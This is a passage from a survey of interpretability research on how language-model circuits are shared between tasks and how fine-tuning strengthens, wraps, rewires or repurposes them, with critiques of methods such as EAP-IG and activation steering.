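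This is good evidence of functional reuse in the sense defined earlier, since a prediction from one task held in another with very different text. It also shows that a network can contain heads capable of helping with a task that don't help because they lack a useful input, as happened with the inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues speculate that the information arrives too late. The content gatherers sit in layers 11 to 13 and the inhibition heads in layers 12 and 13, so the signal about which object matters may not be complete when the inhibition heads run. If that's right, training that produced the signal a few layers earlier could improve performance on the task by recombination, with no new heads, but nobody has tested this.

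### Circuits that recur everywhere

Li and Subramani raise the most serious objection to this line of work. They argue that circuits overlap between unrelated tasks as well as related ones, so a shared component may be one that every task needs and may tell us nothing about whether the tasks share a method.

They extracted circuits for six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, name completion, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects, and the easy and hard halves of ARC, a set of school science questions. The models were Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version, and Qwen3 4B. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they ranked the model's components with EAP-IG and called the top 10 per cent that prompt's circuit, $C_i$. The task's circuit $S$ consists of the components that appear in at least half of these. To measure how consistently the model uses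 the same parts for one task, they computed

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|},$$

which is the average share of a prompt's circuit that the task's circuit covers.

For specificity, they ablated circuits and measured the damage. Let $\Delta_A^B$ be the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating task $B$'s circuit. The specificity gap for $A$ is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A} \Delta_A^B,$$

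the damage from losing its own circuit minus the average damage from losing one of the other five. If ablating the addition circuit costs addition 60 points, and ablating the other circuits costs it 59 on average, the gap is one point and there is little reason to call it the *addition* circuit.

| Circuit made of | Method | Median reuse | Gap, zero ablation | Gap, mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
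| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| MLP neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

A model uses much the same heads and MLP blocks for every prompt in a task, and for the other tasks as well. The neurons it uses vary more, both between tasks and between prompts. Ablating a task's own neurons reduces performance on that task far more than ablating another task's neurons, and only about 4 per cent of the neurons in a typical prompt's circuit recur in the circuits for half of the prompts.

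Name completion shows why neurons can vary so much within one task. Li and Subramani repeated the analysis in Gemma 2 2B with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents the residual stream with a few active features from a large learned set. Ablating the 256 features common to most name-completion prompts left accuracy at 100 per cent, but ablating each prompt's own top features sharply lowered the probability of the correct name. They conclude that the common features encode the sentence template, while the features that determine the name differ from prompt to prompt. A circuit averaged over many prompts can therefore miss the units that determine the answer. Overall, feature circuits in this model were about as specific as neuron circuits and only slightly more consistent.

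Some of the missing specificity at the coarser level arises because EAP-IG ranks MLP blocks very high. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the circuit for an addition prompt has 24 components on average, 23.7 of them MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the same 26 blocks must share at least 22, so their Jaccard index is at least 0.85 whatever the blocks do. Ablating either circuit would also remove nearly every MLP block, and the model could perform few tasks without them. Ablation therefore has little power to distinguish one task's circuit from another's. Llama 3.2 3B has the same problem, since its addition circuit includes all 28 blocks.

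Relevance patching includes more heads, so this problem affects its results less. However, ablating its circuits reduced accuracy only slightly more than ablating random sets of the same size and composition (by 11 per cent of the original accuracy, on average), and components that matter so little can't show much specificity. The gap averaged 5.4 points across models, but it was about 13 points in the two Gemma models and about zero in the other three.

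Li and Subramani's most informative test ablated parts of circuits rather than whole circuits. For each task, they kept only the components that appeared in every prompt's circuit. Then, for each pair of tasks, they separated the shared components from those exclusive to one task. If each task had its own mechanism, ablating its exclusive components should mainly harm that task. This was true of addition, where ablation removed 95 per cent of accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, ablating the exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as the task they belonged to, or more, and for three of the five it hardly affected the task itself.

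### What remains of "the circuit for X"

Changing the method used to find a circuit can change the result more than changing the task. EAP-IG and relevance patching produce circuits for the same task that overlap with a Jaccard index of only 0.23, which is low for two methods meant to find the same circuit. EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks overlap at 0.56. This comparison somewhat overstates the problem, because EAP-IG tends to select MLP blocks, which inflates the 0.56. Under relevance patching, the shared components make up only 11 to 31 per cent of the union of two tasks' circuits.

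The phrase "the circuit for addition" can mislead, because the same parts may also serve other tasks and another sound method may find different parts. Researchers who propose such a circuit should state the method, the kind of component and the threshold they used, and should also ablate the circuit on unrelated tasks. They should run the same test before reporting that two behaviours, such as sycophancy and lying, share a circuit, since arithmetic might share it too.

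A proponent of functional reuse can answer that reuse predicts low specificity, because ablating mover heads that two tasks rely on has to damage both. Li and Subramani themselves suggest that models may develop general operations under training pressure and that the common core may be worth studying in its own right. In Llama 3.2 3B, the six task circuits share 17 components (14 MLP blocks and three heads). One of the heads attends mostly to the marker at the start of the text, as heads that do little commonly do. The other two attend to the relevant words whichever task the model is doing.

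The reply is sound, but accepting it means giving up the idea that one can edit a single ability by editing its circuit. Overlap alone isn't enough to support the reply, because an MLP block that only puts words into a usable form for later layers would also appear in every circuit. The repair experiment provides the extra evidence for the mover and inhibition heads. Merullo and colleagues also counted only attention heads in their 78 per cent figure, so general-purpose MLP blocks can't account for it, and the tasks they used for comparison overlapped much less. Their finding therefore holds up fairly well against Li and Subramani's criticism, at least for that pair of tasks in that model. Most reports of overlap don't include an experiment like this.

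Because whole components have low specificity, switching them off is probably a poor way to add or remove a behaviour for safety. Li and Subramani note that their results apply less directly to interventions on directions in activation space. A block can carry many directions, and changing one need not disturb the others as much as deleting the block would.

### Running one task on another task's circuit

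Cross-task faithfulness is a stricter test than overlap. It measures how well one task's circuit performs a different task on its own. Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024) applied it in *Circuit Compositions* to a small model that they had trained on ten string-editing operations, including copying a string, reversing it, swapping its first and last symbols, and repeating its last symbol ("echo"). The model has about 58 million parameters and an encoder-decoder design, in which one stack of layers reads the input and another writes the output.

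Mondorf and colleagues found each circuit by learning a mask over the individual outputs of attention and MLP blocks. The mask $m$ contains a 1 for every unit to keep and a 0 for every unit to replace with its average. Training adjusts the mask to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(m) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1,$$

where the first term is small when the masked model's predictions match those of the full model, and the second counts the units kept. They checked the procedure on small transformers compiled from written programs, for which the correct circuit is known, and it recovered every neuron.

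The circuits for echo, repeat and swap could also copy strings accurately, as might be expected, since each of these operations includes copying most or all of the input. But this overlap also makes a high score easy to get. "Copy" and "echo" produce the same output except at the end, so a circuit for one will score well on the other even if it gets the ending wrong. Mondorf and colleagues therefore added a score that uses only the positions where the two correct outputs differ.

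They then combined circuits with set operations, such as taking every unit in either of two circuits, and reported that the combinations could account for tasks beyond those of the original circuits. This directly shows that parts found separately can work together. However, the training data already included composed operations, so the combined circuits describe an ability the model had learned. The result doesn't show that training would lead a model with two separate skills to combine them.

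Cross-task faithfulness can also show that circuits with similar structure are not interchangeable. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (2026) compares circuits for arithmetic with circuits for purely linguistic tasks, including two parsing tasks designed to highlight what arithmetic expressions and sentences have in common. The two parsing circuits were sometimes close together when the researchers grouped circuits by similarity, but neither could do the other's task. The arithmetic-parsing circuit also did not group consistently with the other arithmetic circuits, and the circuits for ordinary arithmetic handled arithmetic parsing imperfectly.

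### The same sum in different words

If reusing a circuit helps a model apply an ability to new inputs, models that use the same parts for "2 + 5" and "two plus five" should do better on the second. *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning* (de Varda, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 13 base models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The models' median accuracy was 87.4 per cent on sums written in digits, 36.4 per cent in English words, 17.9 per cent in Spanish and 6.8 per cent in Italian.

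De Varda and colleagues gave the model pairs of problems that differed only in the sign, such as 44 + 22 and 44 − 22, and recorded its answer to each. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the model preferring the plus answer. Because they used the model's own answers, right or wrong, they could find the neurons it used in formats where it usually fails. They defined the numeric circuit as the top 1 per cent of neurons for sums written in digits.

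This circuit overlapped with the English one at a Jaccard index of 0.145, the Spanish one at 0.078 and the Italian one at 0.069, in line with the models' accuracy. These indices are small but well above the roughly 0.005 expected from two random selections of 1 per cent of the neurons. Across the 13 models, overlap correlated with accuracy in English (0.75) and Spanish (0.58), but the correlation in Italian (0.47) was not statistically significant. The sample is small, and several of the models are different sizes of the same model, so size alone might raise both overlap and accuracy.

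Comparing problems within a single model removes that worry. De Varda and colleagues added up the contributions of the numeric-circuit neurons on each word problem and called the sum the loading. Loadings were higher on problems the model answered correctly. In English, this relation was significant in 12 of the 13 models, with a median correlation of 0.38. Accuracy was close to zero when the loading was low, and higher loadings improved it but still left many failures. Engaging the numeric circuit therefore looks nearly necessary for a correct answer, but far from sufficient. Direct patching of the same neurons supported the result, so it doesn't depend on the linear estimate used in attribution patching.

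The loading is a useful but not exceptional predictor of correctness. In Llama-3.1-8B it matched or beat classifiers trained on the model's activations. In English it explained 11.0 per cent of the variation in correctness, against 11.9 per cent for the model's uncertainty about the next token. In Spanish it explained 5.3 per cent, against 20.4 per cent for uncertainty. De Varda and colleagues say that they have no theory of why the method works and can't infer what the neurons compute. The study supports a link between using the same neurons and transferring an ability, but it doesn't establish that those neurons perform the same step in both formats.

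*Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) compares the neurons used for arithmetic in symbolic form, computer code and word problems. For all four basic operations, the overlap among the three formats peaks for a small set of top-ranked neurons and then falls as lower-ranked ones are included. The formats thus seem to share a core of top-ranked neurons, with other neurons tied to one format.

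Different tasks may follow the reverse pattern. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) searched a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model for small sets of attention heads sufficient to tell correct from incorrect examples in grammar, equations and arithmetic word problems. They ran the search 20 times. Among heads selected in at least half the runs, those for grammar and equations overlapped by about 20 per cent. Among heads selected in 95 per cent of runs, there was almost no overlap, even between equations and word problems, so the most consistently selected heads were also the most specialised. However, heads were selected by whether a classifier could read the distinction from the last layer, and, as with any probe, this leaves open whether the model uses the distinction. The selected heads also varied between runs, perhaps because more than one set is sufficient.

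In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for shared features in a far more capable model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. They found features that respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. These were active when the model solved a written sum and when it worked out the publication year of a journal volume, although that text contained no explicit addition problem. When asked for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the model used the same features for smallness and for the relation of opposites, and separate features for the language of the answer. These results come closer to showing functional reuse than a count of shared heads does, because the researchers could describe what the features respond to and change the answer by intervening on them. However, they traced the features in a replacement model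 that only approximates the original, and they reported that the method gave a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

### Does sharing help a model generalise?

Heads found on artificial prompts can also matter for ordinary language. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M long strings of two symbols in different proportions and looked for heads through which the counts affected its choice between "yes" and "no". They then gave the model sixteen short reports, such as "the item is open" or "the item is not closed", and asked whether one state had more support than the other. Ablating eight heads chosen only on the symbol strings lowered accuracy by 8.2 percentage points. Ablating random sets of eight from the same layers, a control that many studies of overlap lack, lowered it by 0.8 points.

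Although heads can be reused on a quite different kind of text, those chosen for one ordering of the symbols didn't always work for another ordering of the same symbols. The scores ranged from −0.84 to 0.89, where 1 means that patching the heads fully reproduces the effect of changing the counts and 0 means that patching does no better than leaving the heads alone.

Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Extrapolation by Association*, asked whether training on one task can extend the range of another. They trained small transformers, with six layers and six attention heads per layer, to add numbers written in reverse. Models trained on numbers of up to 16 digits failed on longer ones. When the models also learned a related task, such as subtraction, on numbers of up to 32 digits, many could also add the longer numbers, which they had never been trained to add. Copying the first number, a task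 with the same format but no arithmetic, gave no such benefit, so seeing longer inputs was evidently not enough.

To see whether the two tasks used the same heads, Cai and colleagues ablated each of the 36 heads in turn and measured how much accuracy fell on each task. Across training checkpoints, the pattern of losses across heads became more similar between the two tasks as the model's performance on long additions approached its performance on the longer task. For arithmetic, attention patterns also became more similar. For string tasks, only the ablation results followed this trend. The unrelated copying task showed no correlation on either measure.

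These results suggest that shared heads produce the transfer, but both might instead follow from some other change during training. The ablation measure may also be misleading. A model that already fails on long additions has little accuracy left to lose, so if the ablations used long inputs, its losses would look different from those on the other task regardless of which heads it used. The similarity of attention patterns in arithmetic isn't affected by this problem. Success also varied considerably among models that differed only in their random starting weights.

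Cai and colleagues found a related effect in SmolLM-360M, a small pretrained language model. They fine-tuned successive checkpoints from its pretraining on addition and on finding paths through mazes. Later checkpoints coped better with longer inputs, even though the maze task used tokens the model had never seen before fine-tuning. The new tasks could apparently use something from pretraining, but the team didn't identify which components were responsible. One could ablate the suspected heads before fine-tuning, keep them ablated throughout, and compare the result with ablating random heads from the same layers. If the advantage disappeared only when the suspected heads were ablated, the evidence that reuse caused it would be much stronger.

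## What fine-tuning does to circuits that already exist

Fine-tuning can change what a model's existing circuits do. For example, an attention head that serves two tasks may stop serving one of them. Researchers have compared circuits before and after fine-tuning and found four types of change. Fine-tuning can strengthen a circuit, making it better at the same job. It can add a small change that hides an old ability. It can rewire a circuit, keeping most of the components but changing which connections matter. It can also repurpose a component or direction, which stays in place but has a new effect on behaviour. One training run can make several of these changes, and which type researchers find depends partly on what they measure.

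### Strengthened: which object is in the box

Training a model on arithmetic can make it better at entity tracking (keeping track of what a text has said about each of several things). Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues investigated why in *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024). Their prompts place seven objects in seven lettered boxes ("The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q" and so on) and end with "Box F contains the". Guessing at random among the seven objects would be right 14 per cent of the time.

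They first used path patching to find the circuit in LLaMA-7B, and kept 72 attention heads in four groups:

1. Structure readers act at the first mention of the box's letter and gather information about the clause around it.
2. Position detectors act at the letter in the question and use that information to establish where in the list the right object is.
3. Position transmitters carry the position to the last token.
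4. Value fetchers use the position to attend to the object and copy it to the output.

The middle groups of heads carry a position, which the researchers had not expected. To test this, they took the output of these heads from a prompt with a question about the third box and patched it into a run on a different prompt with a question about the first box. The model then tends to name the third object in the new prompt, whatever that object is and whatever letter its box has.

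They then tested the same 72 heads in three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-7B, replacing the output of every other head with its average.

| Model | Further training | Accuracy, whole model | Accuracy, 72 heads alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | None | 66% | 66% | 1.00 |
| Vicuna-7B | Users' conversations with a chatbot | 67% | 65% | 0.97 |
| Goat-7B | Arithmetic, with LoRA | 82% | 73% | 0.89 |
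| FLoat-7B | Arithmetic, all weights | 82% | 72% | 0.88 |

Random sets of the same number of heads scored at most 1 per cent. Patching also indicated that each group of heads had the same role in all four models, although Prakash and colleagues could only infer the structure readers' role from their attention patterns. Matching roles are much better evidence of reuse than a count of shared heads, because they concern what the heads do.

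Fine-tuning kept the original method and nearly all of the original heads, but those heads were no longer enough to explain the performance. Vicuna is a weak test because fine-tuning hardly changed its accuracy. Goat gained 16 points, but the original heads on their own gained only 7. When the team searched for the circuits of Goat and FLoat from scratch, they found 175 heads in each, including nearly all of the original 72. Fine-tuning had therefore added about a hundred heads that do the same jobs.

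To find out where the improvement came from, Prakash and colleagues patched activations from Goat into LLaMA. They ran both models on the same prompt and replaced the output of some of LLaMA's heads with Goat's. Replacing the value fetchers' output raised LLaMA to Goat's full accuracy, and replacing the position transmitters' output also helped considerably. Patching from FLoat gave similar results. Goat and LLaMA evidently still encode the information these heads carry in compatible ways. The experiment is less useful for locating the improvement, because the value fetchers come last and their output already reflects everything the earlier heads did. The gain from the transmitters suggests that some of the improvement begins before the value fetchers.

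Prakash and colleagues also conclude that developing base models responsibly could greatly reduce the risk of fine-tuning introducing dangerous behaviour. This is a broad conclusion to draw from one task and three fine-tuned versions of one model, none of them trained to do anything harmful. The researchers say they would need to test more tasks and models to establish whether mechanisms typically persist through fine-tuning.

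### Covered by a thin layer: the ability that seemed to be gone

Prakash and colleagues studied an ability that fine-tuning improved, while *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (Jain, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) examines abilities that fine-tuning appears to remove. The experiments mostly used small transformers trained on artificial strings, so that the researchers knew what each model had learned. In the main experiment, a model learned to count how often a given letter occurs in a string. In one version, 99.9 per cent of the counting examples were for the letter *a* and 0.1 per cent were for *b*. The researchers then fine-tuned the model to count *b*, using strings that always contained exactly one more *b* than *a*.

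A model in this situation doesn't have to learn to count *b*. It can go on counting *a*, which we can write as $f(x)$, and add one at the end:

$$y = g(f(x)), \qquad g(n) = n + 1.$$

Jain and colleagues call $g$ a wrapper. After fine-tuning, the model's accuracy at counting *a* collapsed, so anyone judging by its answers would say that it had lost the ability. Three tests suggested otherwise:

- **Pruning.** Deleting just 5 to 15 neurons restored the model's ability to count *a*, while its accuracy on the new task fell correspondingly.
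- **Probing.** A linear classifier could still read the number of *a*s from the residual stream, at much the same layers as before fine-tuning.
- **Reverse fine-tuning.** When the researchers retrained the model on the original task, it reached perfect accuracy in about 3,000 steps. A comparison model that had originally learned to count *b* needed 4,500, and got there only at the higher of two learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the weights). Where the first model had seen plenty of *b* examples in pretraining, it recovered in 100 to 1,000 steps.

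The pruning result is the most persuasive of the three. Deleting neurons can't add much to a model, so if removing a dozen of them restores accurate counting, most of the counting mechanism must still have been there. The other two results are weaker because the gap between 3,000 and 4,500 steps is modest, and a probe can detect a number that the rest of the model doesn't use.

The experimental design favoured wrappers, because the fine-tuning data made "count *a* and add one" the easiest solution. Fine-tuning also used low learning rates, one-tenth or one-hundredth of the pretraining rate. At the higher rate, probes recovered the old count less accurately when the model had seen few *b* examples. In models compiled from hand-written programs, the higher rate also changed what the model attended to when the data offered no shortcut. The claim that fine-tuning rarely alters underlying abilities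 therefore holds for light training on related tasks, but is less certain for heavier training.

Jain and colleagues repeated two of the tests on language models trained on TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories. They fine-tuned models that could write plot twists to stop writing them, then trained them to write twists again. In the most effective version, the fine-tuned models put twists in 12 per cent of stories, the same as a control model that had never been trained on twists. After 300 steps of retraining, they put twists in 69 or 81 per cent of stories, depending on the learning rate, compared with 44 per cent for the control. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up. Almost all the published percentages are multiples of one-sixteenth, so each may come from as few as 16 stories. Even so, the control lagged behind every fine-tuned model at both 30 and 300 steps, and its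 training loss never fell as low as theirs.

Jain and colleagues inferred from these results that training a chat model for an unrelated purpose could accidentally remove its "safety wrapper". They could not test this prediction on their models because none of them refused requests.

It is easy to see wrappers everywhere, because one can always describe a fine-tuned layer as the old layer plus a correction. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, write each layer's output as

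$$f_{\text{tuned}}(x) = f_{\text{pre}}(x) + \big[f_{\text{tuned}}(x) - f_{\text{pre}}(x)\big]$$

and show that scaling the part in brackets changes what the model does. In Llama 2 13B, making it 25 per cent larger increased the model's agreement with Christian beliefs by 24 per cent. But this equation holds for any two models of the same design, even if training rewrote every weight. It measures how much fine-tuning contributes to an answer, and it doesn't show that the contribution is small or confined to a few neurons, which is what the wrapper hypothesis requires.

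### Rewired: the same components with different connections

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Fine-Tuning Mechanisms of LLMs via Circuit Analysis*, objected that earlier studies had mostly used tasks the model could already do, or had fine-tuned it on general data. They argued that fine-tuning would be expected to build on what the model had already learned in those conditions. They instead chose mathematical tasks that Pythia-1.4B does poorly before fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning raised its accuracy from 18.3 to 79.2 per cent on addition and subtraction with numbers up to 300, and from 15.7 to 91.5 per cent on extending number sequences.

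The researchers saved ten checkpoints during fine-tuning on each task, found the circuit at each one with EAP-IG, and kept the 5 per cent of connections with the highest scores. They counted how many components entered or left the circuit between consecutive checkpoints, averaged these counts, and divided by the number of components in the starting circuit. They did the same for connections. By this measure, connections changed two to three times as much as components. Connections also changed more than components under full fine-tuning and in two other models, GPT-Neo-2.7B and OPT-6.7B. Most of the changes to connections were in the middle layers, and the early layers hardly changed.

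Some of this difference would appear even if nothing had been rewired, because a component stays in the circuit as long as any one of its connections does. Suppose each connection has a 30 per cent chance of dropping out between checkpoints, independently of the others. A component with four connections leaves only if all four drop out, which has a probability of $0.3^4$, or less than 1 per cent. Noisy score estimates would therefore make connections look less stable than components. Recomputing the circuit at a single checkpoint with fresh prompts would give a useful baseline for how many connections change when the weights stay the same.

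A change in a connection's score also doesn't show what changed in the network. The score depends partly on how sensitive the error is to the receiver's input, and training can alter that sensitivity by changing a component many layers later, without changing the sender or the receiver. It is therefore safer to say that the circuit diagram was rewired than that the weights were.

There is better evidence that these changes matter for learning. Wang and colleagues modified LoRA so that the five layers with the most changed connections received larger corrections than the rest. Accuracy on number sequences was 92.2 per cent, compared with 81.7 per cent when they picked the five layers at random and trained the same number of parameters. The difference was 5.2 points for sums up to 300 and only 0.5 for multiplication and division. The selected layers usually also had their own learning rate,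 which would explain part of the gap if the random layers did not have one. The method also requires fine-tuning the model once beforehand to find out which layers to select.

The same experiments provide some evidence of recombination. Base Pythia solved only 0.9 per cent of two-step problems such as (61 − 45) × 45. Wang and colleagues merged the circuits for addition/subtraction and multiplication/division, and found that 69 of the merged circuit's top 100 connections were also in the top 100 of the two-step circuit. However, the two single-step circuits already shared 51 of their top 100. To show that the model learned the new skill by joining old parts, researchers would need to undo the new connections and see the skill disappear.

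These results conflict less with Prakash and colleagues' than they seem to. Both teams found that most of the original components stay in use. Prakash and colleagues did not track connections through training, but a circuit that grows from 72 to 175 heads must gain many new connections.

Reuse becomes less reliable when the task is new to the model. Chen, Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Beyond Static Interpretability*, argue that in this case the neurons that look important before fine-tuning differ drastically from the ones that govern the task afterwards. This is a practical problem for developers who locate a task's neurons first and then train only those. Their remedy is to take a small trial step, $\Delta\theta$, by training on 1 per cent of the data, and extrapolate from it. If $E_\theta(a)$ is the estimated effect of neuron $a$ on the task and $S(\theta)$ is the gradient of that estimate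 with respect to the weights, then

$$E_{\text{after}}(a) \approx E_\theta(a) + \tfrac12\big[S(\theta) + S(\theta + K\Delta\theta)\big] \cdot K\Delta\theta,$$

where $K$ sets how far to extrapolate. They average over ten values of $K$, since nobody knows in advance how far training will go.

This is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding that circuits had a faithfulness of about 80 per cent or more even in Pythia before it was fine-tuned for maths. A faithful circuit reproduces what the model does, and a model that gets 18 per cent of sums right mostly produces wrong answers. The parts that produce those answers need not be the ones that produce right answers after fine-tuning. A circuit found in a base model is therefore a poor guide to how the fine-tuned model will do something the base model couldn't.

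### Repurposed: the direction that came to mean "go back"

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and they often backtrack, abandoning one approach for another partway through, typically with a word like "Wait". In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied whether fine-tuning had built this behaviour from scratch or had used something already in the base model. They examined DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a reasoning model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B.

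They collected 300 pieces of working from the reasoning model and had GPT-4o mark where it backtracked. They then ran the same texts through both models and computed a direction for each from its own residual stream at layer 10:

$$v = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{shortly before backtracking}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{all the texts}).$$

The direction was computed from a window 13 to 8 tokens before the backtracking, usually at the start of the previous sentence. Directions from this window steered the reasoning model better than ones computed at the backtracking itself. Because the window comes before the word "Wait", the direction is also less likely to represent just that word.

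The researchers added each direction to each model as it generated text, and measured backtracking by the share of words that were "wait" or "hmm". The base model's direction made the reasoning model backtrack about as well as the reasoning model's own direction did. Neither direction made the base model backtrack at any strength they tried.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.74, which means that about 55% of the squared length of one lies along the other. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would typically have a similarity of about 0.02. But that is a weak baseline, because Ward and colleagues computed both directions from the same texts in two closely related models. The steering results are stronger evidence that the models share a representation.

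They also ruled out some simple explanations. They multiplied the base model's layer-10 direction by the matrix that turns final activations into token scores, which shows the words a direction favours directly. It didn't favour "wait" or "but". Directions from later layers did, but they were worse at inducing backtracking, so the layer-10 direction must work through later components. Adding the model's average activation, amplifying its existing activations, and adding directions computed from other kinds of reasoning step all had much less effect.

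This is the clearest available example of a representation that survives training while its effect changes. The same intervention at the same layer has different effects in the two models, as the definition of repurposing requires. Fine-tuning is also unlikely to have merely strengthened something the base model did weakly, since strong steering did not make the base model backtrack at all.

Ward and colleagues studied only one reasoning model. The direction is present almost everywhere in the model's reasoning, including where the model doesn't backtrack, and the model sometimes backtracks where the direction is absent. Steering with the direction induces backtracking at moderate strengths but not at small ones. Ward and colleagues suspect the direction is one of several signals that together trigger backtracking, and they present the result mainly as proof that base models can contain representations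 of this kind.

In a control experiment, adding random noise also made the reasoning model write "Wait" noticeably more often, though less often than adding the direction did, and the text seemed to stay coherent. Fine-tuning may therefore have taught the model to reconsider whenever its activations are unusual, in which case the direction works partly by making them unusual. To test this, researchers could identify the later components that respond to the direction and restore their base-model weights. If steering then stopped working but noise still caused backtracking, the model would have learned a specific response to this direction.

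We also don't know what the direction does in the base model. Ward and colleagues conjecture that it represents a more abstract concept, which the two models use differently. The direction has gained an effect, but until someone identifies that concept, we can't tell whether it has also lost one.

### An inherited route through fewer heads

Training on security text seems to have done the reverse of arithmetic training, which spread entity tracking over more heads. *Inherited Circuits, Learned Semantics* (Fetterman, 2026) compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Foundation-Sec-8B-Instruct, which was built by training Llama 3.1 8B further on cybersecurity text and then on instructions. Both models classified PowerShell scripts as malicious or benign, using 293 matched pairs of scripts that contained similar suspicious commands.

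In the security model, much of the evidence passes through four heads in layer 12. Patching these heads reduced the average margin in favour of "malicious" by about 81 per cent, from 4.71 to 0.89, and changed the verdict in 87 of the 293 pairs. Fetterman concludes that the model inherited this route from Llama and that security training concentrated it in a few late heads. Both models descend from the Llama 3.1 8B base model and had separate instruction training, so a route they share probably dates from pretraining. As with entity tracking, later training kept an existing route, but the number of heads that carry it can evidently go up or down.

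### Do the layers that change most matter most?

If the parts of a model that fine-tuning changes most were also the most important to the task, one could find them by comparing activations before and after. Li, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, tested this in four models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. They fine-tuned all the weights of each model on six datasets, two each for sentiment classification, question answering and translation. For every layer, they measured how much the attention patterns had changed and what share of the task's total attribution score belonged to connections in that layer.

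The two measures were only weakly related. The important connections were concentrated in a few layers, often not the ones whose attention had changed most. Activations changed most in roughly the last tenth of the layers. Some mismatch is expected because the residual stream carries changes forward, so a late layer can receive very different activations even if training barely changed its own weights. How much a layer changes is therefore weak evidence of whether fine-tuning altered a function there.

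Li and colleagues also fine-tuned models on one task and tested them on a dissimilar one, for example testing a model on sentiment before and after training it on translation. Performance on the second task usually fell. Across 24 pairs of tasks, it tended to fall further when the two tasks shared more of their important components. It fell less when the researchers froze the shared components and trained the rest. Freezing any components limits how much a model can change, so the relevant comparison is with freezing an equal number of components that the tasks don't share.

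This looks like the opposite of the result from de Varda and colleagues, who found that models were more likely to solve sums in words correctly when they engaged the neurons they use for sums in digits. The difference is probably due to the tasks. "Two plus five" needs the same operation as "2 + 5", so shared neurons help. Sentiment and translation tasks use their shared components differently, so training on one can make those components work less well for the other. For refusal, fine-tuning a chat model on legal or medical text is closer to the second case, because the new data don't train the model to keep refusing.

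### Stable activations, changed features

Comparing raw activations can also understate how much fine-tuning changes a model. In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) fine-tuned four copies of Gemma 3 1B on different tasks. Chopra then compared the residual stream before and after fine-tuning, using the cosine similarity of the raw activations and, separately, of their features in a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder's weights stayed fixed, so any difference came from the fine-tuned model.

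| Fine-tuning task | Raw, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Features, layer 7 | Features, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.960 | 0.874 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.968 | 0.894 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.980 | 0.898 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools (50 examples only) | 0.999 | 0.976 | 0.949 | 0.873 |

The paper reports the lowest figure as 0.557 in its results but 0.509 in its introduction, without explaining the difference. With either figure, the raw activations hardly seem to change, while the features change a great deal, especially late in the network.

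Part of the contrast arises because vectors with a high cosine similarity can still differ substantially. For two vectors of equal length, a similarity of 0.96 means that the difference between them is $\sqrt{2 - 2 \times 0.96} \approx 0.28$ times that length, which is large enough that a behaviour could change. The autoencoder may also exaggerate the change, because its features switch on only above a threshold, so a slight shift can turn one off completely, and because it learned its features from the model before fine-tuning. A comparison with random shifts of the same size would show how much of the drop in feature similarity is specific to fine-tuning.

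Chopra also reports that safety training alters earlier layers more than the other tasks do. The evidence comes from breaking down the shift caused by fine-tuning into its main directions, nudging the original model's activations along each one, and counting how many features switched on or off. At layer 7, safety training had three directions that switched an unusually large number of features, while each of the other tasks had one. Mathematics and tool calling had more such directions at layer 22 than at layer 7. The similarities in the table don't show that safety training has a greater effect on earlier layers, since at layer 7 the refusal task changed both the activations and the features less than the sentence and mathematics tasks did.

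A difference between three and one is weak evidence for a general claim, and it comes from a single-author study of a very small model. That model had already been trained as an assistant, so the experiment concerns additional safety training and may not apply to how models first learn to refuse. But the claim is worth testing in larger models, because Wang and colleagues found that fine-tuning on mathematics barely changed the early layers. If both results hold up, specialising a model could leave the early stages of its safety mechanism unchanged but alter how later layers use their output.

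### What "the function was kept" can mean

In the notation used earlier, a component reads $h$ from the residual stream and writes $c_\theta(h)$, which the rest of the network, $D_\theta$, turns into an answer. When people say that a function survived fine-tuning, they may mean any of these.

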